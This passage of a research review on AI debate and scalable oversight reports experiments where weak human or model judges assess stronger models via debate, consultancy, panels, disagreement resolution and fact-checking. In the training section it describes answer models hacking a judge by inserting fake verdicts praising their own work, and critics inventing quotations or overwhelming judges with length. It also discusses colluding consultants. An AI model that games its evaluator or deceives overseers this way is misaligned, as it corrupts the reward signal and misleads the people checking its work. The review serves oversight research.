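People gained from debate, but the small open models did worse with it. If debate helps most when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, both groups should have gained the most, because Carro and colleagues consider them furthest from Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that, among the models, debate may work best at an intermediate gap, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debater and the small models too far from it. But GPT-5.2 could answer as many of the questions beforehand as Claude Sonnet 4 could, so neither was clearly closer to the debater on this task. The researchers also didn't measure how many questions Claude Opus 4.5 could answer, so the size of the gap is unknown for every judge.

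Comparisons among people avoid some of these problems. People whose general belief was wrong gained 24 points in accuracy (20.0% to 44.4%), while those whose belief was right gained 9 (61.7% to 70.2%). The first group had about twice as many mistakes to correct, so starting accuracy is still a problem here, though a smaller one. Carro and colleagues use low confidence before the debate as a rough sign of a wider gap. People with low confidence gained about 4 points more than confident people, but this difference could be due to chance.

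### Panels of judges

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 human judges who had already given their verdicts into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant.

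These are the largest gains in the study, but part of the increase is arithmetic. If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is above p when p is more than 50% and below it when p is less. Individually, the 216 judges gained 13 percentage points in accuracy. Suppose they went from 45% to 58%. By the formula, majority accuracy would rise from 43% to 62%, almost exactly what happened. Voting magnified the effect of the debate because the debate moved individual accuracy from below 50% to above it. Voting would also magnify a harmful effect that crossed 50% in the other direction. The votes also reuse verdicts already counted in the other results.

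Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy in either group. In the group of 127, people discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, and accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the group of 105, each person discussed the question with two models that argued opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

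Panels of models again used assigned beliefs. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that voted independently were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. When three copies had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Carro and colleagues count the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which may account for most of that drop. Copies in the minority gave in far more often than those in the majority, whether or not they were right. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

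Discussion did help seven-member panels drawn from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The debate had lowered it from 61.3% to 58.3%, so the net gain was 3 points. The panel members also had different invented backgrounds, such as religion and politics, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds mattered.

### Claims about COVID-19

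*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong beliefs. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o served as both debater and consultant, with reference sources to cite, and judges could question it. Each person judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

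| Human judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by 7 points. They report that it helped mainstream judges most, based on a 15-point lead over consultancy compared with 5 points for sceptics. That conclusion depends on using consultancy as the baseline, because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. The 7-point gain is a little smaller than the 10-point gain across Carro and colleagues' three groups, but Rahman and colleagues' judges started from a much higher level.

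Confidence made a clearer difference here. Among people who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence.

The model judges read debates by GPT-4o too, so there was no capability gap when GPT-4o was the judge and a wide one when Qwen-2.5-7B was. They scored 69.8% and 70.7%, about the same as each other and as the human judges. Qwen did 19 points better with debate than with consultancy, the widest margin of any judge. The same small model's accuracy fell by 10 points in Carro and colleagues' debates, so its size alone can't have caused that fall. However, these results compare debate with consultancy, not with the models' unaided answers, so it's hard to tell how much the models learned from the debates.

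When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, its accuracy after debate rose to 77.3%, or to 78.5% if the debaters also knew these details. On the technology questions, GPT-4o was right after debate 95% of the time when given a persona with the true belief and 27% of the time when given one with the false belief, so the effect of a persona probably depends heavily on the beliefs it includes.

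In consultancy, where people hear from a single adviser, they ended up with the right answer 84% of the time when GPT-4o argued for it and 37% of the time when GPT-4o argued against it. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which side to argue. If GPT-4o had done so and these rates had stayed the same, it would have needed to choose the correct side about 70% of the time for people to match their 70.1% score under debate.

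### When the judge knows the model's answer

Someone checking a model's work usually knows which answer the model would give by itself, and may start out trusting it, while the judge in a debate doesn't know the model's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking in two experiments, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

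In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and then discussed them freely with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's original answer every time (p = 0.007). Half of them first read arguments for both options, a simple form of debate without replies. This group scored 73% and the other 69%, but the overall difference wasn't reliable. When the model was wrong, though, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), with no measurable loss when it was right. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but it matches Kenton and colleagues' (2024) finding that, with model judges, arguments for both sides helped most when the stronger model was wrong.

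People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people drew out a contradiction or pieced together useful information. The overall score implies that people were right about 82% of the time when the model's original answer was right. Both rates are very close to those for the COVID-19 consultancies.

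They also show when human checking raises accuracy. If the model is right on a share r of the questions, the judge's accuracy is

0.82r + 0.38(1 − r)

The judge's final answers are right more often than the model's only when the model is right less than about 68% of the time. Above that, the judge changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The rates of these changes would vary with the questions and the model, but a judge whose rates stayed the same would become less useful as the model improved.

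The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check it. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74% (p = 0.19), so neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

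After the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One participant who could not understand a legal question wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Some of the rise in confidence may be sound reasoning. Suppose someone believes that the model is right 75% of the time and that a search would expose one in five wrong answers. If the search finds no error, their confidence should rise to 79%. But it should fall sharply if the search exposes an error, so this reasoning needn't raise average confidence in wrong answers. A large group that researched the questions before seeing the model's answer would help separate the two explanations.

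The list itself was also poor. In the conference version of the study, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. They thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, probably because GPT-4 was suggesting where to look for errors it had missed itself.

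Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial, in which people using an assistant outperformed both the assistant alone and people working alone. On the MMLU exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering the questions they already knew and trusting the assistant on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The pattern did not appear on the reading-comprehension questions, because nobody had time to read the stories and people had little prior knowledge to use.

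The conference version recommends open consultancy as a baseline, and its researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten that baseline with human judges and a frontier model. If GPT-4o were an honest adviser, someone who accepted its own answers to the technology questions would have been right 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the people who read a debate between copies of a stronger model.

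## Fact-checking and cooperation as alternatives to plain debate

After a debate, the judge has two conflicting arguments and must work out alone which one is right. Two experiments from 2026 tried to make this easier. In one, the strong models tried to settle their disagreement before the judge gave a verdict. Judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate. In the other, the judge could have individual statements fact-checked, but it made more mistakes than without the checker. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also study the weaknesses of plain debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

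### Settling the disagreement before the verdict

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow their method from human mediation, where a mediator helps two parties reach agreement instead of ruling for one of them. Two strong models, which they call consultants, first answer a multiple-choice question independently. If the answers differ, the consultants discuss them as follows:

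1. Each consultant reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says which side has the stronger argument on each.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning in a few steps, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the two answers now match, the discussion ends. Otherwise the consultants repeat the process, for up to five turns.
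5. The judge reads both final answers with their reasoning and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer that both consultants support.

The list of conflicts is meant to reveal the "crux", the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. A weak judge should find it easier to check one step than to weigh two long arguments.

In one published example, the solver must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The question asks for the correct intermediate result, which is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude Sonnet 4 initially chose 3/7 and GPT-4o chose 6. On the first turn each adopted the other's answer, and on the second they switched back. On the third, GPT-4o changed to 3/7 and Claude kept that answer, noting that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out one of the sevens. The judge confirmed 3/7.

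The consultants nearly agreed on the wrong answer, 6. Claude switched to it on the first turn, and the discussion would have ended there if GPT-4o had kept its original answer. When the same two models debated the puzzle, Claude had to defend 3/7 throughout. It pointed out the missing seven, and the judge chose the correct answer.

### Accuracy against debate and other baselines

The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set covering more than 100 subjects. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and one of them was right. They tested two pairs of consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

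In the debates, each model defended its own original answer for five rounds, whereas some models in the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2024 had to argue for answers they had not chosen. In double consultancy, both models argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments.

| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
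| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Direct answering is a poor baseline here because a judge working alone has to choose among all the options, while a judge who has heard from the consultants can narrow the choice to two. Guessing between those two would give 50%, so debate did no better than chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges scored only 33–44% after a debate, which suggests that the debates misled them.

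Debate also scored almost 8 points lower than double consultancy. Jiang and colleagues write that protocols with interaction generally beat double consultancy, but debate beat it in only four of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set, while disagreement resolution beat it in nine.

The last row of the table is a harder baseline. A developer who always accepted Claude's answer would have been right 64.4% of the time, 8 percentage points more than a judge who read the outcome of Claude's discussion with GPT-4o. With the other pair, a judge who read the outcome of the discussion was more accurate than Kimi alone by less than 3 points.

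To rule out that the protocol merely favours the better consultant, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on subsets where each consultant was right about half the time, so always trusting the same one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 59% and beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, which is the best evidence that the discussion itself helps find the right answer.

However, the benefit depended heavily on the questions. On these balanced subsets, judges scored 66–77% on GPQA and 60–67% on SuperGPQA, but 34–52% on Humanity's Last Exam. For GPT-4o and Claude, discussing these hardest questions led to accuracy below chance.

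### When both consultants agree on the wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 discussions that ended in agreement, although it was told to check the reasoning and allowed to overrule the consultants. The published accuracies imply that at least 215 of those 607 answers, more than a third, were wrong. Elasky and colleagues saw similar deference in judges that repeated a critic's verdict instead of checking it.

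The judge's accuracy therefore depends mainly on the consultants:

judge accuracy ≈ share of discussions ending in agreement on the right answer + share ending without agreement × q

Here q is the chance that the judge picks the right one of two conflicting answers. A debate always ends without agreement, so its accuracy is about q. If q is the same under both protocols, disagreement resolution is more accurate whenever the share of agreements that are right exceeds q. In the experiment, about 63% of agreements were right, while judges picked the right side of a debate about half the time. The judge had to decide only the 12 discussions that ended without agreement.

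Whether the consultants change their minds for good reasons matters much more. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed right and wrong answers, and the rates per turn follow from their figures:

| Consultant | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

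A consultant that responded well to evidence would give up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Kimi came closest to this, which may be why its pair did better. GPT-4o nearly always gave up its answer, right or wrong, so the result of its discussions depended largely on Claude.

The models' stated confidence gave little warning that an agreement was wrong. Jiang and colleagues count "high" confidence as 75%, "medium" as 50% and "low" as 25%, then square the difference between that number and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The consultants scored 0.07–0.14 when right and 0.41–0.55 when wrong, so they were often confident in both cases.

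This also weakens a theoretical result in the paper. Jiang and colleagues prove that for a weak enough judge, disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate if the consultants' confidence is accurate enough. Their proof guarantees that the consultants agree on the right answer with probability at least

1 − 8 × (the worse consultant's average score)

But even a consultant that is never wrong can score no lower than 0.0625 on the experiment's confidence scale. The guarantee therefore cannot exceed 50%, and the case for the protocol depends on the measured accuracies.

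### Consultants that might mislead

Disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable than debate to a dishonest consultant, although Jiang and colleagues, who assume that the consultants are honest, write that the two are similarly vulnerable. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest consultant only has to win over the other one, and the judge then reads two arguments for the same wrong answer, whereas in a debate the honest model keeps objecting until the judge decides. A partner that gives way as readily as GPT-4o did could be won over in a single turn.

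To make the consultants more persuasive on GPQA, Jiang and colleagues had each consultant in turn write up to four versions of its argument, and the other model picked the most convincing. In separate runs, they told a consultant to seek agreement or to resist it. Accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 71.4% under all these conditions. But none of the conditions required a consultant to defend an answer it believed to be wrong, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate deception.

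Debate has a related weakness. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the debaters really oppose each other. If two debaters stopped disagreeing, the judge might notice something was wrong. But under disagreement resolution, two models that had colluded would look the same as two that had honestly settled their differences.

In the forum discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Julian Michael objected to debates without real opponents. His objection applies here too, particularly because Jiang and colleagues did not train any models with the protocol. Training that rewarded consultants for agreeing might teach them to agree sooner rather than to find the right answer.

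### Stronger judges did better with debate

Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each question set by their accuracy when answering directly. Disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the two stronger tiers. They conclude that cooperation helps most when the judge is weak.

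They report this only for GPT-4o and Claude, leaving out the second pair because its judges did not differ significantly in ability. The ranking is also unreliable for the first pair. On GPQA, Gemma-3-4B answered 33 of 126 questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini answered 31, both about what guessing among four options would give. This made Gemma the stronger judge, yet it gained 15.9 points from disagreement resolution while GPT-4o-mini gained 3.6, the opposite of the general pattern. On SuperGPQA, GPT-4o-mini ranked above Gemma.

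If the pattern is real, it probably comes from debate. The judge has almost no influence on the outcome once the consultants agree, so a better judge changes little under disagreement resolution but can improve the outcome of a debate.

### A judge that can check single statements

Fact-checking leaves the debate unchanged and gives the judge a source of reliable information. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program could confirm only that a quotation appeared in the story. In 2026, a researcher tested a more flexible checker in debates about three invented continents.

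Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a page-length description of each continent and 106 questions that required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate. The judge, either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not read the description, but it could ask an "oracle" whether the text supported a particular statement. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model with access to the description, and it could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

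The table gives the share of debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five checks than with none. The 70B judge's mistakes rose from 6 in 318 debates to about 30, far too many to be chance. For the 8B judge, only the increase with two checks is unlikely to be chance. The result for 20 checks comes from just 39 debates, and a judge without any checks would also make fewer than one mistake, on average, in that many.

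To find out what went wrong, the researcher read debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle but incorrectly with it, and found two kinds of mistake.

About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began with a statement from the honest debater that was true or "directionally true" (right in substance but slightly off in wording). The oracle marked the statement false, and the judge then decided against the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said it had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed".

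About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors began with a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as proof that the debater's answer was right. In the example of the price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, a debater claiming that the price is unchanged could say that both percentages are the same. An oracle would confirm this, but it doesn't settle whether the second 20% applies to a larger number.

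A better oracle could prevent many errors of the first kind, and the researcher regards them mostly as a flaw in the experiment's design. Errors of the second kind would remain even with a perfect oracle, because they come from what the judge chooses to check and what it concludes from the reply.

The very low error rate without the oracle is also a reason for caution. A 70B judge that knew nothing about the continents was right 98% of the time, far more often than judges usually are in debates about hidden stories. The wrong answers may have been easy to spot, and the experiment had no direct-answering baseline to show how much the debates contributed. At that level of accuracy, a checker could add at most about two percentage points but could cause a much larger drop.

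### A wide gap or a weak judge

The 8B judge made about ten times as many mistakes as the 70B judge without the oracle. Because the debaters were 70B models, using the 8B judge widened the capability gap as well as lowering the judge's absolute ability, and either change could explain the extra mistakes. The researcher suggested that the 8B model might be too small to choose reliably however strong the arguments were. If so, it might fail even in a debate between equally weak models. The 70B debaters might also have been too weak to construct a convincing but subtly wrong argument, in which case the experiment shows little about strong debaters.

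Separating the two explanations requires changing the debaters as well:

| | 8B debaters | 70B debaters | Much stronger debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B judge | Not tested | 18.6% wrong | Not tested |
| 70B judge | Not tested | 1.9% wrong | Not tested |

If the 8B judge also made many mistakes with 8B debaters, the judge's low ability would be the more likely cause. If the 70B judge began to fail with much stronger debaters, the gap in ability between judge and debaters would matter even for a fairly capable judge. The comparison would still be imperfect, because stronger debaters also argue better for the right answer.

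Jiang and colleagues' comparison of judges has the same problem, because they changed the judges but kept the same consultants. When Engels and colleagues varied both sides, the results suggested that the judge's absolute ability matters, at least within the range they tested. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also proposes a threshold based on the judge's ability, not on the gap between the judge and the debaters. The smallest judges that Carro and colleagues tested had a position bias that would hurt them whoever was debating.

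These experiments have different implications for human supervisors depending on whether judges fail because of their own low ability or because of the gap in ability between them and the debaters. A human expert overseeing a far more capable system would face a wide gap but could still recognise an irrelevant fact or follow a short proof. If low ability causes most of the failures, tests with very small judges are too pessimistic about that expert. If the gap causes them, a capable judge could also fail once the debaters were good enough. The researcher behind the fact-checking experiment doubted that even human-level ability would eliminate the errors, since people also misread fact-checks and trust a speaker because of a true but irrelevant statement.

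## Training a stronger model against a weaker judge

Most of the judges described so far assessed fixed answers. In training, the judge's verdicts become the reward, and the answer model learns to give answers that get a higher reward. A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers can then fail, because training changes the kind of answer it has to judge.

Suppose an answer model gets 60 of 100 problems right. The judge accepts all 60 and rejects 38 of the 40 wrong answers, so it is 98% accurate. The other two wrong answers cite a theorem that doesn't exist, which this judge always accepts. Training reinforces whatever earned a reward, so the answer model starts to cite invented theorems when it can't solve a problem. Once half of its wrong answers do this, the judge accepts 80 answers instead of 62, and its accuracy falls to 80%. The answer model still solves only 60 problems, but its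 average reward has risen from 0.62 to 0.80. A developer without an answer key would see only the higher reward, which looks like progress.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this kind of judge hacking.

### The rewards and the word limit

The answer model was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that Kenton and colleagues did not train during the experiment. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except in one comparison run.

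The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The answer model started slightly below that level and quickly overtook the judge during training, but the gap stayed small. At its best, the answer model trained with debate solved 74.7%, 8 points more than the judge. All five of the original pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested had wider gaps in solve rate.

The debate runs use proposer-critic debate, with the same model in both roles and its reasoning hidden from the judge. In the baseline, the judge reads only the solution. Either way, it gives eight independent verdicts, which set the rewards:

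answer model's reward = accepting votes / 8

critic's reward = 1 − answer model's reward

If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the answer model gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. With a single vote, a solution the judge usually accepts could get the same reward as one it accepted by chance.

These rewards affected the critic's behavior more than its instructions did. One version of the instructions called the critic an "honest broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Critics told to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

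Each critique also had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The limit didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning.

After training, a developer would keep only the model's first solution to each problem and discard the critic. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks push the answer model towards correct solutions.

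### Tracking the judge

Kenton and colleagues measure the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let a be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, b the right answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it accepts and d the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. A judge that guesses scores about 0, however often it says yes. In the example with the invented theorems, the MCC is 0.96 at first. After training it is

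(60 × 20 − 0 × 20) / √(60 × 40 × 80 × 20) = 0.61

The measure also captures the opposite failure, in which a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers. If the judge rejected all 40 wrong answers but also half of the 60 right ones, its MCC would be 0.53.

Small changes in MCC need some caution, because the coefficient depends on the share of answers that are right. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones scores 0.49 when the answer model is right 65% of the time and 0.46 when it is right 75% of the time. The score falls because the answer model has improved, even though the judge is no easier to fool.

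### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The answer model's accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% | 73.69% |
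| True answers | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers, but this estimate is very uncertain. It would be 23% if the accuracy with a critic were at the lower end of its interval, or 66% if the accuracy with true answers were at the lower end of its interval instead. The intervals are also too narrow, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. Only one training run used true answers, compared with three for the baseline and four for debate.

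Comparing peaks probably understates the practical benefit of debate. The researchers found each peak by checking the answer key, but a developer who had the key wouldn't need a judge. Without the key, a developer can't tell when to stop training, and the baseline loses a lot of accuracy if training stops late, while the debate version loses little. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the 2-point difference.

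Part of the stability might come from slower learning, since a model that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. But slow learning doesn't obviously explain why accuracy stayed level. When the researchers matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, the answer model showed no consistent improvement after about 40% of training, and the critic none after about 25%. That left the answer model plenty of time to start hacking the judge. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would show how much of the difference comes from the critic.

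### How the answer model fooled the judge

Without a critic, the answer model learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or an opponent who could find no mistakes. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed the problem was faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

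In one problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, and each lands on top of a pile. A secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The answer model counted the possible sets of letters left over from the first seven, which gives 2⁷ = 128, and assumed that letter 9 was always typed next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, those possibilities give k + 2 orders, and summing over all the sets gives 704. The answer model then praised its own logic at length, writing as the critic and the judge. The real judge made the same assumption about letter 9 and accepted 128.

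Judge hacking may have carried over so well to problems outside the training set because the same trick works on any problem, whereas each new problem needs its own mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the model trained on true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. For the model trained on the judge's verdicts, the difference in reward between practised and new problems was much smaller, because it had partly learned how to please the judge.

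With a critic present, the answer model still took shortcuts but stopped writing fake verdicts. In one debate, it claimed to have found the minimum of an expression. The critic correctly replied that an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one at the claimed minimum, and the judge rejected the answer model's solution.

Two simpler remedies made matters worse. The first showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, in the hope that the judge would spot a wrong solution more easily beside a correct one. The answer model learned to exploit the judge even faster. The second required the answer model to write short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the model had to follow the format as well as solve the problem.

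### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, while keeping the answer model and the problems the same. The weakened judge was much easier to fool, both with and without a critic, but adding a third turn, in which the answer model rebuts the critique, offset much of this effect. The judge's MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither, and accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the answer model became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique. In preliminary runs, the normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, and rebuttals had also added nothing in most experiments without training.

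The transcripts are less encouraging. Critics facing the weakened judge mostly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the answer model had misread the problem, often in bold type or capital letters, and the judge tended to accept these claims. The valid critiques were nearly all about copying errors. When the answer model could reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics after reading both sides. Perhaps a rebuttal helps mostly by countering false claims, which would explain why it makes a difference only with a judge that accepts them.

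Kenton and colleagues also instructed some answer models to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. These models started with far lower accuracy, but training raised it to about the same peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. One early solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In some of the runs with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to mislead. It kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, yet the answer model's peak accuracy was about the same as without the instructions. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might not stop as easily as one that was instructed to deceive.

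### Critics that win by length

The debate results depend on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. The answer model's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the critic to hack the judge unless something restrains the players.

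The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before it writes, while the answer model has to anticipate any objection. A word limit reduces that advantage but also rules out some honest critiques. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and if the critique leaves it out, the judge will reward the wrong answer.

It was also hard to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict. The second explanation would make this judge unusual,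 because Elasky and colleagues had found that judges largely adopted a good critic's verdict.

### A similar experiment with the opposite result for the judge

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and found that the judge got worse under debate. Their answer model and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which was clearly weaker from the start. The shorter format had a single critique, and the longer one added a reply from the answer model and a final response from the critic.

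The answer model's accuracy rose under every form of training. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than a baseline without a critic but worse than training on true answers. In the longer format, however, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critics had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. Some first agreed that the solution was correct and attacked it only in their final turn, when the answer model could no longer reply.

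The answer model kept improving even though the judge rejected its correct work, because the training method compares several solutions to the same problem and only the differences in reward matter. A judge that accepts 10% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones is a poor judge, but right solutions still receive ten times as much reward on average. The training signal disappears only when right and wrong solutions receive the same average reward.

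Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the dataset. The other team used MATH, an older collection of competition problems. Kenton and colleagues say that team's model had largely mastered MATH, both at answering the problems and at judging its own solutions, and they think this led the team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The team had kept only the two hardest levels of MATH to leave room for improvement, but found that a copy of Qwen3-30B was an almost perfect judge before training began.

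The choice of dataset can explain why debate had less to add, but it doesn't explain the harsh critiques. Length seems a more likely cause. Critiques could be up to 768 tokens long, or several hundred words, and the critics in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs also won by overwhelming the judge. In both experiments, a critic with enough space learned to exploit the judge, but the answer model's accuracy collapsed in one and rose in the other. The other team's results come from a single run per protocol, and the team had spent more effort refining the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

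When the team replaced the Llama judge with Qwen3-30B, which was as capable as the debaters, the critics still learned to make the judge reject correct solutions, but more slowly and less severely. The answer model's accuracy no longer differed clearly between protocols, because a critic can do little to improve a nearly perfect judge.

### Best-of-N instead of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, so Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, used best-of-N sampling to estimate what training would produce. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, more than 50,000 texts costing about $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

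Arcadia Alignment could then simulate stronger or weaker players by choosing among the texts. With the solutions ranked from 1 (least convincing) to 50 (most convincing), a best-of-n answer model submits the solution ranked r with probability

(r / 50)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / 50)ⁿ

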